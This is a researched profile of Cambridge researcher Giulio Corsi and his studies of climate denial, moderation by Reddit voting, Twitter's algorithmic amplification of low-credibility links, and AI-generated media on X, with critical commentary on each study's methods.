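# Giulio Corsi: career and research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

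## Who is Giulio Corsi, and what is Corsi's role at Cambridge?

Giulio Corsi is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies how technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), affects the reliability of public information. According to an undated University of Cambridge staff profile, *Giulio Corsi*, Corsi is a Research Associate at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and leads its work on epistemic security, which means protecting a society's ability to produce, share and judge reliable information. Corsi has published on climate denial on internet forums, the ranking software of social media platforms, AI-generated images and the safety of language models. Much of this research uses statistics and machine learning to trace doubtful material through very large collections of social media posts.

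The work matters to AI governance because governments have few good tools against false content, and AI makes such content cheaper to produce. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Disinformation and Misinformation*, Corsi (2023) presented the problem to nuclear safety and security regulators at the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Factual accuracy is hard to determine objectively, most governments hesitate to regulate the flow of information, and the platforms' efforts to regulate themselves have largely failed. This matters to nuclear regulators because people in an emergency must decide quickly whom to believe, and a convincing fake could delay the response or lead them to do something dangerous.

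### Education

Corsi holds an MPhil (a master's degree) and a PhD, both from Cambridge. *Our Team*, the staff page of CARMA, a think tank where Corsi has also worked, confirms both degrees. Corsi's public profiles don't give the subject or year of the MPhil or mention any earlier degree.

UKRI, the United Kingdom's public research funder, lists Corsi's PhD studentship in Cambridge's Department of Land Economy, which teaches law, economics and environmental policy together. The project was titled *Climate Change and Artificial Doubt*, and the studentship ran from 30 September 2018 to 30 November 2021. Those dates cover the funding, not the award of the degree, and the finished thesis may have a different title.

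The project started from what some scholars call the "consensus gap" between climate scientists, who overwhelmingly agree that humans are changing the climate, and the public, much of which thinks the question is open. Corsi's proposal followed researchers who blame this gap on deliberate campaigns. These campaigns produce junk science or give the remaining uncertainties far more weight than the settled findings, online, in newspapers and even in peer-reviewed journals. The resulting doubt makes ambitious climate policy look less legitimate and gives politicians a reason to delay. Corsi reasoned that with less misinformation, more people would accept the science and support action, and regulation would come sooner.

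The last step is the weakest, because people can accept the science and still oppose a carbon tax. The proposal described public pressure as a promising strategy, not an established effect.

By the time Corsi submitted the thesis, its focus had shifted from people who manufacture doubt to people who challenge them. *Dr Giulio Corsi*, a profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), describes a PhD on how online activism can counter false claims about climate change. The PhD was jointly funded by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public funder of social science, and the Cambridge Trust, which awards scholarships at the university.

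The year of Corsi's doctorate is less clear. The CSaP profile has "Dr" in its heading, but its text still describes the thesis as recently submitted, so someone probably updated only the heading. The same text appears in the Climate Social Science Network's *Giulio Corsi*, where the list of articles ends in 2021. Corsi used the title "Dr" at the IAEA meeting on 28 September 2023, so the doctorate was awarded by that date.

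### The Centre and the post

Corsi joined the Leverhulme Centre around the end of the PhD. No profile gives a starting date, but the text that mentions a recently submitted thesis already describes Corsi as a Research Associate there. The university and CARMA also use "Research Associate", while CSaP uses "Research Fellow" in its heading and "Research Associate" in its text.

The Centre opened in 2016 to study the nature, ethics and impact of AI. It is funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, through a grant of £10 million, according to CSaP. According to the Centre's *About the project*, its staff come from fields including machine learning, philosophy, literary studies and design, and it has partner groups at Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

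Within the Centre, Corsi worked on AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint project with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. The project's researchers ask how AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways, look for measures that would help across many possible futures, and then work with governments and companies to get those measures adopted. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI: Futures and responsibility* lists strands on foresight, governance, safety and the global politics of AI, and names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as programme director.

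In the talk to the nuclear regulators, Corsi said that beliefs formed on false information can hamper an emergency response in the short term and wear away trust in institutions over years. A society weakened in these ways would also handle other dangers badly, which is why false posts on social media matter to a project about extreme risks.

Corsi's listed affiliation changed between 2023 and 2024 because of a reorganisation at Cambridge, and the change doesn't indicate a new job. At the IAEA in September 2023, Corsi was listed under both of the Cambridge centres behind AI:FAR. Corsi (2024), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Disinformation and Misinformation in the Nuclear Context*, a February talk for the World Institute for Nuclear Security, listed the Institute for Technology and Humanity instead, as did a 2024 paper on AI-generated media. According to its *About* page, the institute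 launched in November 2023 and has three member centres, the two behind AI:FAR and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. It describes itself as an umbrella structure under which the centres continue their own work.

### A second post at CARMA

By December 2024 Corsi had a second employer, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). CARMA's *Managing the Risks of Transformative AI* describes the organization as a research and policy think tank. Its staff page, undated except for a 2024 copyright line, lists Corsi as a Senior Researcher alongside the Cambridge post. The page also credits Corsi with contributing to a large IAEA-led assessment of how the most advanced AI could disrupt the response to a nuclear emergency.

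Corsi's subject at CARMA is the balance between harmful and protective uses of AI. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed the idea from military strategy, where scholars ask whether attack or defence has the advantage and what that does to the chance of war. The three researchers put society as a whole in the place of the country under threat. They treat AI as largely neutral in itself: software that recognises patterns can spot an intruder in a computer network, and it can also help an attacker escape notice. Six factors, in their scheme, tip a system one way or the other:

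- what the system can do, in range and in depth;
- who can use it, and under what controls;
- how easily others can modify it;
- how its makers release it and how it spreads;
- what safeguards surround it;
- the social and political setting.

Corsi and colleagues argue that attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting a weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending everything at once. One example, from Corsi's earlier field, is the deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording of a person. Almost anyone can make one with easily available tools, while defenders must detect deepfakes on many platforms and keep up as they improve. The paper's classification is based on known cases, and it does not measure which side is ahead.

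It is unclear whether Corsi still holds the Cambridge post in late 2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* directory, which has a 2026 copyright line, does not list Corsi. But it also omits John Burden and Haydn Belfield, whom the Centre lists as AI:FAR researchers, so Corsi's absence is weak evidence of a departure. Corsi's profiles show no change of post in 2025 or 2026.

### Epistemic security and its vocabulary

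Cambridge had a project on "epistemic security" before Corsi took up the post. Elizabeth Seger ran it in 2020, while Corsi was still a doctoral student. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", and "security" shifts attention from single false statements to the whole system through which a society gains knowledge.

Corsi gave the IAEA audience a working definition of epistemic security as the protection and improvement of the processes by which people produce information, process it and use it to form beliefs and make decisions. Corsi described the information environment as a complex system with feedback loops, in which a small cause can have a large effect, and divided it into three stages: the generation of information, its circulation, and its acquisition by people who then form beliefs. This division is useful because each stage has its own weak points and remedies.

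The basic distinction at the generation stage is intent. Misinformation is any false or misleading content, whatever the motive of the person sharing it, and disinformation is the subset that people spread in order to deceive. Synthetic media are images, video or audio generated or manipulated artificially, now mostly with AI. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of writing to produce and interpret language.

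Corsi calls generative AI a "threat-multiplier". False content is as old as communication, but human writers and forgers tire, cost money and work slowly, while an AI system is limited mainly by computing power. In both nuclear talks, Corsi said that AI can produce more content, produce it fast enough to exploit events as they unfold, do so at very low cost, and tailor it to a particular person's preferences and weaknesses. The size of the multiplier depends on how capable the models are and how many people have access to them. To illustrate model capability, the 2024 talk compared images from four generators, from DALL-E 2 of April 2022 to DALL-E 3 of October 2023.

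This argument about supply gives good reason to expect more fakes, but the slides contain no figures on how many people see them or change their minds as a result. Measuring that requires data from the second stage.

Most of Corsi's own measurements concern how content circulates online. Large platforms use recommender systems, software that selects and ranks posts for each user. Algorithmic amplification is the extra visibility that content gets because of such a system. Researchers have no single way of measuring it, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable. Because they cannot check millions of posts by hand, researchers often treat a link to a low-credibility domain, a website that rating organisations judge unreliable, as a sign of false content. This method can misclassify true stories from unreliable sites and false ones from respectable sites.

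According to the CSaP profile, Corsi's research centres on community-based moderation, in which ordinary users affect how others see or understand a post by voting it up or down or adding an explanation. The best-known organised form is Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes. Corsi has taken less interest in the removal of false content by platforms' own staff or software. The focus on community-based moderation continues Corsi's PhD interest in activists who answer climate denial themselves.

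In the talks, Corsi recommended better media literacy and "pre-bunking" for the third stage, where people take in information and form beliefs. Pre-bunking means warning people about a misleading claim or trick before they meet it, and Corsi favoured acting early because false content is hard to correct once it circulates widely. The remedies for the earlier stages included watermarks that identify AI-generated material, norms for releasing models responsibly, limits on access to the specialised chips that AI developers need, and early-warning systems for coordinated campaigns. Some of these would be far more intrusive than others. Restricting access to chips would also hold back much harmless AI development, a drawback that the slides don't cover.

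### Collaborators

Corsi's co-authors have changed with the subject of the research. Corsi wrote two articles on climate denial with the journalist Stella Levantesi, one for *The New Republic* in 2020 and one for the website DeSmog in 2021. Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both worked on epistemic security at Cambridge, joined Corsi for a study of how Reddit users moderate false claims.

Corsi co-wrote the 2024 paper on AI-generated media on X with Bill Marino and Willow Wong. According to ing.dk's speaker biography *Bill Marino*, Marino was a lawyer, founded a start-up and managed products at Adobe and Stability AI before starting a PhD in computer science at Cambridge. Those two companies developed Firefly and Stable Diffusion, two of the image generators in Corsi's nuclear talks.

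Corsi wrote the offence-defence paper with Richard Mallah and Kyle Kilian of the think tank CARMA. Mallah founded and leads CARMA, and Kilian, who spent over a decade in American defence and intelligence work, heads its team covering Corsi's subject.

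## Can online communities moderate false claims about climate change?

Corsi's doctoral project was about people who challenge climate denial, but most of Corsi's early publications examined the vocabulary and themes of denial and the people who spread it. In the 2024 Reddit study, Corsi turned to the people who read these claims and asked whether their votes hide unreliable material.

### Articles on climate denial, 2020–2021

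The Climate Social Science Network's profile of Corsi lists a 2020 article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The article concludes, as its title states, that there is no evidence that anyone rebranded "global warming" as "climate change". The rebranding story appeals to people who reject climate science because it implies that scientists changed the label when the warming failed to appear. But global warming is the rise in average temperature, while climate change also includes changes in rainfall, storms and ice. The second term is not new either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, has had it in its name since 1988.

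Levantesi and Corsi argued in *Climate "Realism" Is the New Climate Denial*, a 2020 article for The New Republic, that climate deniers had changed their vocabulary. As outright denial became harder to defend, its supporters began to call themselves "realists" and their opponents "alarmists". These labels make scientific warnings look emotional and turn a question of evidence into a political quarrel. Scientists can describe a range of possible futures without knowing which will occur, and people who dismiss the worst of them as hysteria exploit that limited uncertainty by treating it as ignorance.

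Levantesi and Corsi collected every English-language tweet since Twitter's launch in 2006 that contained certain keywords about climate "alarmism" and "realism", 66,561 in total. Before 2016 there were fewer than 200 a year on average. Use of the terms grew by 900% between January 2016 and March 2020, most steeply from 2018 to 2019, and peaked on the day of Swedish activist Greta Thunberg's "How Dare You" speech at the UN climate summit. Levantesi and Corsi connect the vocabulary to the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that has received fossil fuel money. Heartland hired a young German YouTuber, Naomi Seibt, to counter Thunberg, and launched a website called climaterealism.com. Of the accounts that used the terms most, between 50% and 60% followed Heartland on Twitter.

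Levantesi and Corsi acknowledged that their analysis was not a peer-reviewed statistical study and that they had not compared the rise with the overall growth in tweeting. Twitter was by then growing far too slowly to explain a tenfold rise. A more serious possibility is that the vocabulary became more common because people tweeted far more about climate in general in 2019. The keywords also match tweets by people who mock the terms, and by people who accept human-caused warming but think a particular worst case is unlikely. The evidence shows that Heartland promoted the vocabulary, but following an account doesn't show who took the words from whom.

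A year later the two looked more closely at what deniers were claiming, in DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Are Using These Four Major Scare Tactics* (2021). They collected 300,545 tweets from January 2016 to May 2021 that carried hashtags common among deniers, such as #climatechangehoax. A topic-modelling algorithm, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, then isolated four scare stories in 20,860 of the tweets:

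- climate policy will wreck the economy and impoverish households;
- it is a "Trojan horse" for socialism or communism;
- it will end in a ban on meat;
- it is part of a plot for world control, sometimes called the "Great Reset".

One example of the first story came from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank. It claimed that the Green New Deal, a proposed package of American climate and social policies, would cost households in swing states around $75,000 in the first year. The institute counted $40,240 of home energy improvements as an up-front bill. Levantesi and Corsi replied that households would spread this cost over 30 years, and that it would come to about $1 a month for the median home after energy savings.

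The four stories together account for only about 7% of the collected tweets, which is weak support for the article's claim that fear has become central to denial. The hashtags used to collect the tweets also favored deniers, so the data can't show how common these stories were in climate discussion generally. The ranking is unclear too, because DeSmog describes the economic story as the most widespread, with over 40% of the scare tweets, and then describes the socialism story as the most pervasive in quantity and reach. The finding that scare stories spiked around climate protests and political events, such as the Green New Deal's arrival in the Senate in 2019, is more useful. It fits the peaks around Thunberg's speeches in the earlier article, and it suggests that denial is partly a reaction to the prospect of policy.

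The profile at the Climate Social Science Network also lists a 2021 article by Corsi in the journal *First Monday*, an automated analysis of climate discussion from 2015 to 2019 on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The profile is the only source for the article, and its publication in the journal is unconfirmed.

### The Reddit study

Reddit is a discussion site made up of many communities, called subreddits. Volunteer moderators can remove material from the subreddit they run, but ordinary users also affect what others see by voting posts and comments up or down. The score is upvotes minus downvotes. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which make a score of 8. Reddit calls these points karma. *The Federalists of the Internet?* explains that downvoted material sinks towards the bottom of the page, where fewer people see it, but the votes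 never remove it.

Suppose a discussion has three comments, which Reddit sorts by score (upvotes minus downvotes). The first has a score of 8 and the third has a score of 3. The second, which links to an unreliable website, has 6 upvotes and 1 downvote, for a score of 5. If nine more readers downvote it, its score falls to −4 and it drops below the third. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes a page that displays the top 200 comments in ranked order. In a discussion with several hundred comments, the same nine votes could take the link off that page, though readers who look for the comment can still find it. Reddit also offers other ways of sorting, so the effect of the downvotes depends partly on which one the reader chooses.

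Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2024), in *Crowdsourcing the Mitigation of disinformation and misinformation*, studied Reddit's voting system as a case of "spontaneous" moderation, because Reddit did not design voting as a fact-checking tool and no one asks voters to judge accuracy. According to *How Good Are Communities At Moderating Misinformation?*, a blog post that summarises and quotes the study, they picked out some 9 million comments about climate change from around 2 billion. They then used the credibility ratings of Iffy News, which lists unreliable websites, to find the comments associated with low-credibility domains. This left 23,300, or about a quarter of one percent of the climate comments. People can repeat a false claim without linking to anything, so this share is not an estimate of how much climate talk on Reddit is false.

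The study mainly compared the karma of unreliable comments with that of credible ones. Users voted the unreliable material down, which made it less visible, and the researchers concluded that karma was working as a "de facto moderation mechanism". The difference was strongest from 2016 to 2019 and shrank between 2020 and 2022. *How Good Are Communities At Moderating Misinformation?* gives no figure for the gap, which matters because ten points could bury a comment in a busy discussion, while half a point would hardly move it.

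Users of r/science and r/technology penalised low-credibility material much more heavily than users of other communities did, while those of r/TooAfraidToAsk were more inclined to upvote it. The researchers also checked whether downvoted comments were the ones that disappeared from the site, and found that downvotes and moderators' interventions overlapped significantly in the early years but less so later.

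### Accuracy or loyalty?

Readers may dislike a comment, and so lower its score, for reasons other than its accuracy, such as its tone. Hanley and Durumeric, of Stanford University, found that within individual subreddits, comments on articles from unreliable news sites were on average 32% more likely to be toxic than comments on articles from reliable ones. If people who link to unreliable sites in climate discussions are also ruder, some of the downvotes will be for rudeness.

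Group loyalty is harder to rule out as a reason for votes. The University of Exeter reported in 2022 that the sources people cite in Reddit's climate debate lean somewhat left-wing and environmentalist. Hanley and Durumeric found that comments on articles from unreliable sites appear more often in right-leaning subreddits. A user who votes down a denialist link in an environmentalist community may be judging the evidence or rejecting the other side, and the vote looks the same either way. However, the Exeter researchers found that Reddit's climate communities were highly connected, so voters at least meet opposing views.

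Voting could also work against the science. Boston University's *How Climate Disinformation Spreads* identifies three significant subreddits devoted to climate change, including one driven by scepticism. Voters there could vote down an accurate comment just as easily as voters elsewhere vote down a false one. An average over all low-credibility links can't show whether voters are responding to accuracy or to loyalty. A better test would use claims on which the two conflict, such as an exaggerated forecast of human extinction posted to a community of climate activists. If its members voted that down, the case for moderation by votes would be much stronger.

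Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh attribute the strong results in r/science and r/technology to "epistemic norms", meaning shared expectations about evidence. Neither community exists to promote climate action, so loyalty to that cause is a less plausible explanation there. But r/science is also heavily moderated, and the way moderators set and enforce rules affects who stays and what they think deserves a downvote. This makes it hard to attribute the results to voting alone. The study's best cases may show that voting works well when combined with firm rules, which is less encouraging for platforms that want users to replace moderators.

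The researchers tentatively suggested that the decline after 2020 happened because public attention had moved elsewhere and Reddit's own policies had changed. If the policy changes led moderators or the company to remove the worst material sooner, the remaining unreliable comments would be milder and attract fewer downvotes. The gap would then narrow even if users were as watchful as before.

Downvoting a false claim also does not correct it. Cornale, Tizzani and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Science in the Climate Change Discussions on Reddit*, examined 14 years of discussion and found that only 4.0% of the links in posts, and 6.5% of those in comments, led to scientific sources. Users rarely replied to unreliable sources with scientific ones. A reader who finds a downvoted claim may therefore see that the community disliked it but not learn what is wrong with it.

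### Evidence from other crowds

People can sometimes set their politics aside when they have a clear task. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports an experiment in which crowd workers rated the truth of political statements. It found no evidence that the workers' own party affiliation affected their errors, although the affiliation attached to a statement did. Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026), in *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment*, trained volunteers to find and classify misleading posts during the 2025 Australian election. In a check of only 30 posts, an independent assessor agreed with the volunteers in 81% of cases. The active volunteers leaned left, which may have affected which posts they noticed. They also had training on bias and had to give written reasons. Reddit requires neither before a vote, so these results are better evidence for organised crowds than for spontaneous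 ones.

Community moderation seems to work less well when people's politics are visible. For *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) recruited 432 American partisans and paired each with someone from the same party or the opposing one. The pairs wrote explanatory notes for political posts under instructions modelled on those of Community Notes, and the researchers concluded that overt political signalling limits the benefit of working together. A subreddit whose name or rules signal a political side may have a similar effect on the users who vote there.

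According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), X's Community Notes programme at first displayed whichever note had the most "helpful" ratings, much as Reddit favours the highest score, and this did not encourage interaction across party lines. X now requires support from contributors who usually disagree with one another, which makes it harder for one faction to win by numbers but is slow. In *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues cite an average delay of 15.5 hours and add that contributors rarely agree on notes about contentious political issues. They conclude that crowds should supplement professional fact-checkers, on whose work volunteers often rely anyway. Notes on climate policy could therefore stall, whereas Reddit votes count immediately.

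Neither system appears to reform the people who post. PsyPost's *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit* reports that users whose karma fell noticeably, say from 101 to 99, were more likely to post again than users who lost the same two points less visibly, from 102 to 100. On X, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in how much misleading content users posted after being corrected, though this does not prove there was no change. Earlier research had found that notes substantially reduce the spread of individual posts. If false claims keep appearing at the same rate, readers have to keep voting them down, and on Reddit the gap in scores had already narrowed by 2022.

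## What did Corsi find about recommendation and AI-generated media on Twitter and X?

Corsi published two studies of Twitter, now X, in 2024. Ranking software has much more influence over who sees a post there than on Reddit, where readers can vote an unreliable link down the page. The first study found that tweets linking to unreliable websites got more views than comparable tweets linking to reliable ones, mostly because of one group of very popular tweets. The second found that AI-generated images and videos got over 1.5 billion views in about ten months, and that most of them were not about politics.

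### Unreliable links on Twitter

In January 2023 Twitter began giving researchers each tweet's impression count, the number of times people had seen it. Corsi (2024), in *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*, used these counts to test whether tweets with unreliable links got unusual visibility. The data were about 2.7 million English-language tweets from 15 to 29 January 2023, excluding retweets. Some 2.1 million were about COVID-19 and 600,000 about climate change.

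To sort the tweets, Corsi used published credibility scores for 11,520 web domains, which run from 0 (least credible) to 1 and combine the ratings of several organisations. A tweet counted as low-credibility if the domain it linked to scored 0.4 or less, and as high-credibility if it scored 0.6 or more. Corsi excluded tweets with scores in between or with no rated link, which left 87,769 low-credibility tweets and 187,643 high-credibility ones. The Guardian was the most common high-credibility source on both topics. The most common low-credibility source was the video site Rumble for COVID-19 and Breitbart for climate change. Rumble hosts videos from many people, so its score is a poor guide to the credibility of any one video.

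An account with a million followers will usually get more views than one with a hundred, whatever it links to. Corsi therefore divided the tweets into 16 groups, combining four levels of follower count with four levels of engagement (likes, retweets and similar reactions). A program then drew random samples of both kinds of tweet, matched across the 16 groups, and compared their average impressions. It repeated this 1,000 times, a technique called bootstrapping, to show how much the result depends on which tweets were sampled.

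On average, low-credibility tweets got 19.2% more impressions than credible ones in the COVID-19 data (about 114 more per tweet) and 95.8% more in the climate data (about 475 more per tweet). The climate result is much more certain. Low-credibility tweets got more impressions in 97.9% of the climate samples but in only 84.4% of the COVID-19 samples, which is below the 95% that researchers usually want before they rule out chance.

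### How one group can drive the average

Most of the gap came from the highest-engagement tweets by the accounts with the most followers. In this group, unreliable tweets got 3,148 (30.2%) more impressions than credible ones on COVID-19 and 9,197 (129%) more on climate change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 16 groups are the same size. In 15 of them, the two kinds of tweet get the same number of views, and in the last one the unreliable tweets get 3,200 more views each. The overall average is then 3,200 ÷ 16, or 200 extra views per unreliable tweet, even though an unreliable link makes no difference in 15 of the 16 groups.

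Corsi's figures are even more lopsided than this. If the 16 groups were equal in size, the top group's COVID-19 gap of 3,148 would contribute 197 to the overall gap, which was only 114. Unless the top group was unusually small, credible tweets must have done better on balance in the other 15 groups. The same is true for climate change, where the top group's gap of 9,197 would contribute 575 to an overall gap of 475. So the study gives no reason to think that an ordinary user gained views by linking to an unreliable site. The top group still matters a great deal, because a small number of popular tweets account for most of what people see on Twitter.

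Corsi found that the tweets in the top group were largely conspiratorial and came from big right-wing and far-right outlets. The unreliable tweet with the most impressions cited a Daily Mail article that claimed a British Army unit had spied on lockdown critics.

Corsi then added one characteristic at a time to the 16 groups and recorded how the advantage of unreliable tweets changed. The changes are in percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 12% counts as +2.

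| Low-credibility tweets | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| With right-leaning sources | +6 | +24.3 |
| With left-leaning sources | +0.03 | +6 |
| From accounts with the old verification badge | +155 | +138 |

Tweets that a scoring program rated very toxic, meaning likely to strike readers as rude or abusive, gained 9.9 points in one dataset and 15.2 in the other. Tweets of low or medium toxicity showed no consistent pattern.

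The old verification badge had by far the largest effect. Twitter gave this tick to prominent people and institutions to protect against impersonation, and began replacing it with a paid tick in November 2022. Corsi suggested that the badge acted as a sign of credibility inside the algorithm and helped false content spread. But many journalists with modest followings also had the badge, and they often link to established newspapers. If the badge holders who linked to unreliable sites were mainly commentators with millions of followers, four broad follower groups would be too coarse to correct for the difference in follower counts.

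### Why impressions can't isolate the algorithm

An impression is a view of a tweet, and the algorithm is only one possible reason for it. People may also see a tweet because they follow its author, because a celebrity shared it or because its subject is in the news. Corsi acknowledged that public interest in a topic can affect the figures, and that followers, engagement and impressions increase one another.

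This last problem could distort the main result. For example, a credible tweet that one in 50 readers likes needs 5,000 views to get 100 likes, while an unreliable tweet that one in 100 readers likes needs 10,000. The study would put both tweets in the same engagement group and record a 100% advantage for the unreliable one, even though the difference may come only from how readily readers press the like button. If readers like unreliable tweets more readily, the study instead understates their advantage. Corsi did not test which of these is true, and wrote that clearer causal explanations would require access to the whole system.

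### Tests against a chronological feed

A stronger test compares the algorithm's feed with one that shows the newest posts first. Twitter could do this because it kept a random 1% of its users on the old chronological feed when it introduced personalised ranking in 2016. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, measured how much more likely people with the personalised feed were to see a given set of tweets. They used tweets by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020.

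In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more reach from the algorithm than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking raised the reach of Conservative tweets by 167% and that of Liberal tweets by 43%. But far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, and individual politicians' gains were not significantly related to their party. People on the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the algorithm and shared, which Huszár and colleagues expected to make their figures too low. Their results fit Corsi's finding about right-leaning sources, but the researchers did not measure whether the algorithm favours unreliable ones.

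The closest check on that question is from November 2022, two months before Corsi's data. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) recorded the chronological and algorithmic feeds of 18 automated accounts around the US midterm elections. Their results at first seem to contradict Corsi's. Accounts that followed mostly right-leaning users saw at least one link to a low-quality site in 92.5% of sessions on the chronological feed, but in only 27.1% on the algorithmic one.

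But the algorithm had cut links of every kind. Among the links that remained, low-quality sites made up a larger share than on the chronological feed for left-leaning accounts (9.0% against 3.8%) and politically neutral ones (20.0% against 11.0%). Right-leaning accounts showed no detectable difference. Both studies can be right, because Corsi compared tweets with links only to other tweets with links, which would not reveal a penalty on all links. Twitter's algorithm may have shown people fewer unreliable links in total while cutting them by a smaller proportion than credible ones.

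The algorithmic feed also showed right-leaning accounts false or unconfirmed election rumours in 28.3% of sessions, twice the rate on the chronological feed. Evidence from real users is more favourable to the algorithm. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked people's browsers for three weeks and found that the algorithmic feed contained less news than the chronological one, but slightly more reliable news.

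A randomised experiment from the summer of 2023 suggests another explanation for the gap Corsi found. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Newspapers and news agencies were prominent in Corsi's credible group, so if the ranking already worked this way in January, unreliable sites would have looked amplified only because credible ones were losing views.

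The experiment also measured the feed's effect on readers, which can't be measured from impressions. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to users following conservative activists while on the algorithmic feed and continuing to follow them after leaving it.

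Later audits support Corsi's results on toxicity and political leaning better than they support the main finding. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,120 X accounts that the language model GPT-4o operated in November 2024, each according to a fixed description of a person's background and politics. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. The increase in toxic posts appeared only for left-leaning accounts, where it was 80.3%. Such patterns probably arise because ranking by engagement favours posts that provoke people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social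 media* that Twitter's ranking amplified angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side.

The evidence on large accounts, which produced most of the gap Corsi found, is mixed. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts during the 2024 presidential election and found that recommendations from outside a user's network were concentrated on a few very popular accounts. Morosini and colleagues found no significant overall advantage for authors with above-median followings, although right-leaning users did see more of them. Neither audit rated the credibility of sources, so Corsi's 2023 question has had less follow-up than the question of political bias.

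### AI-generated images and videos on X

In *The spread of synthetic media on X*, Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) studied posts containing AI-generated media. They had no reliable way to detect such media across a whole platform, so they relied on Community Notes. They searched the notes from December 2022, when the programme became available worldwide, to September 2023 for terms such as "deepfake" and "synthetic image". This led them to 682 posts, which they checked by hand, discarding any that had disappeared, lacked data or did not contain AI-generated media.

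The paper gives two figures for the remainder, 556 in its summary and 566 in its methods, while subtracting its listed exclusions leaves 564. The discrepancy is too small to affect the results. Together the posts had more than 1.5 billion views, and three of them account for nearly 14% of that total. A picture of Elon Musk had 77 million views, an imaginary Netflix restaurant had 69 million, and a picture of cats with a hidden message had 61.7 million.

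The share of noted posts with AI-generated media rose almost fivefold between February and March 2023, from a little over 0.1% to just over 0.6%. Midjourney released version 5 of its image generator on 15 March. Within about a week, people had used it to make the famous picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket and fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested. The share then fell and settled at around 0.2% from June to September. Monthly views also fell in April but then rose again, because Community Notes was growing and its users were flagging more posts of all kinds.

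Images made up 76.4% of the sample and videos 23.6%. Most of the videos (58.2%) were political, such as a deepfake of Joe Biden announcing a military draft. For the sample as a whole, the paper is again inconsistent, giving the non-political share as 59.3% in its results section and 77% in its discussion. The lower figure is more credible because it comes with a matching 40.7% for political posts. The higher one may be a mix-up with the share of viral posts that contained images, which was also 77%. The difference matters for the paper's reassuring message, because the lower figure means two posts in five were political.

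Corsi and colleagues also describe 14% of their data as malicious, particularly deepfakes of politicians, although they did not measure harm. Multiplying the share of videos in the data by the share of those videos that were political gives the same figure. If they calculated it this way, they counted satirical videos as malicious and left out images such as those of Trump's arrest.

The claim that images were significantly more likely than videos to go viral is also weak. The researchers called a post viral if its ratio of views to followers was at least ten times the median. Images made up 77% of viral posts and 76.4% of all posts, so they had almost no advantage. Non-political posts had a slightly larger advantage, making up 64% of viral posts and 59.3% of all posts.

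### Paid ticks and visibility

About 57% of the users who posted the AI-generated media had a verification tick, which anyone could buy by then. Median views were 744% higher for their posts than for those of unverified users, but the difference fell to 20% when the researchers divided views by followers.

As a hypothetical example, an unverified user with 1,000 followers gets 1,000 views, and a verified user with 7,000 followers gets 8,400. The verified user has 740% more views, but only 20% more views per follower (1.2 against 1.0), so most of the raw gap is due to audience size. The tick may not explain the remaining 20% either, because the researchers recorded whether an account had one when they inspected it, and its owner could have bought it after the post appeared.

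Later work does find an advantage for verified accounts. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 91,452 posts that had received helpful Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. Verified accounts got more impressions even after adjustment for followers and other characteristics, but they got fewer likes and reposts. This would make sense if X showed verified users' posts to more people, but those people were no more interested in them.

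### What user notes miss

The study by Corsi and colleagues included a post only if a volunteer had noticed it, thought it might mislead people and written a note containing one of the researchers' keywords. The most convincing fakes and posts that few people see may never get a note. Missing the little-seen posts makes AI-generated media look more popular than it is. Another 89 posts had disappeared by the time the researchers looked, and these could have been among the worst. The researchers also deliberately excluded openly labelled AI art. Their percentages therefore apply only to posts that users flag, and can't be used to estimate how much of X is synthetic.

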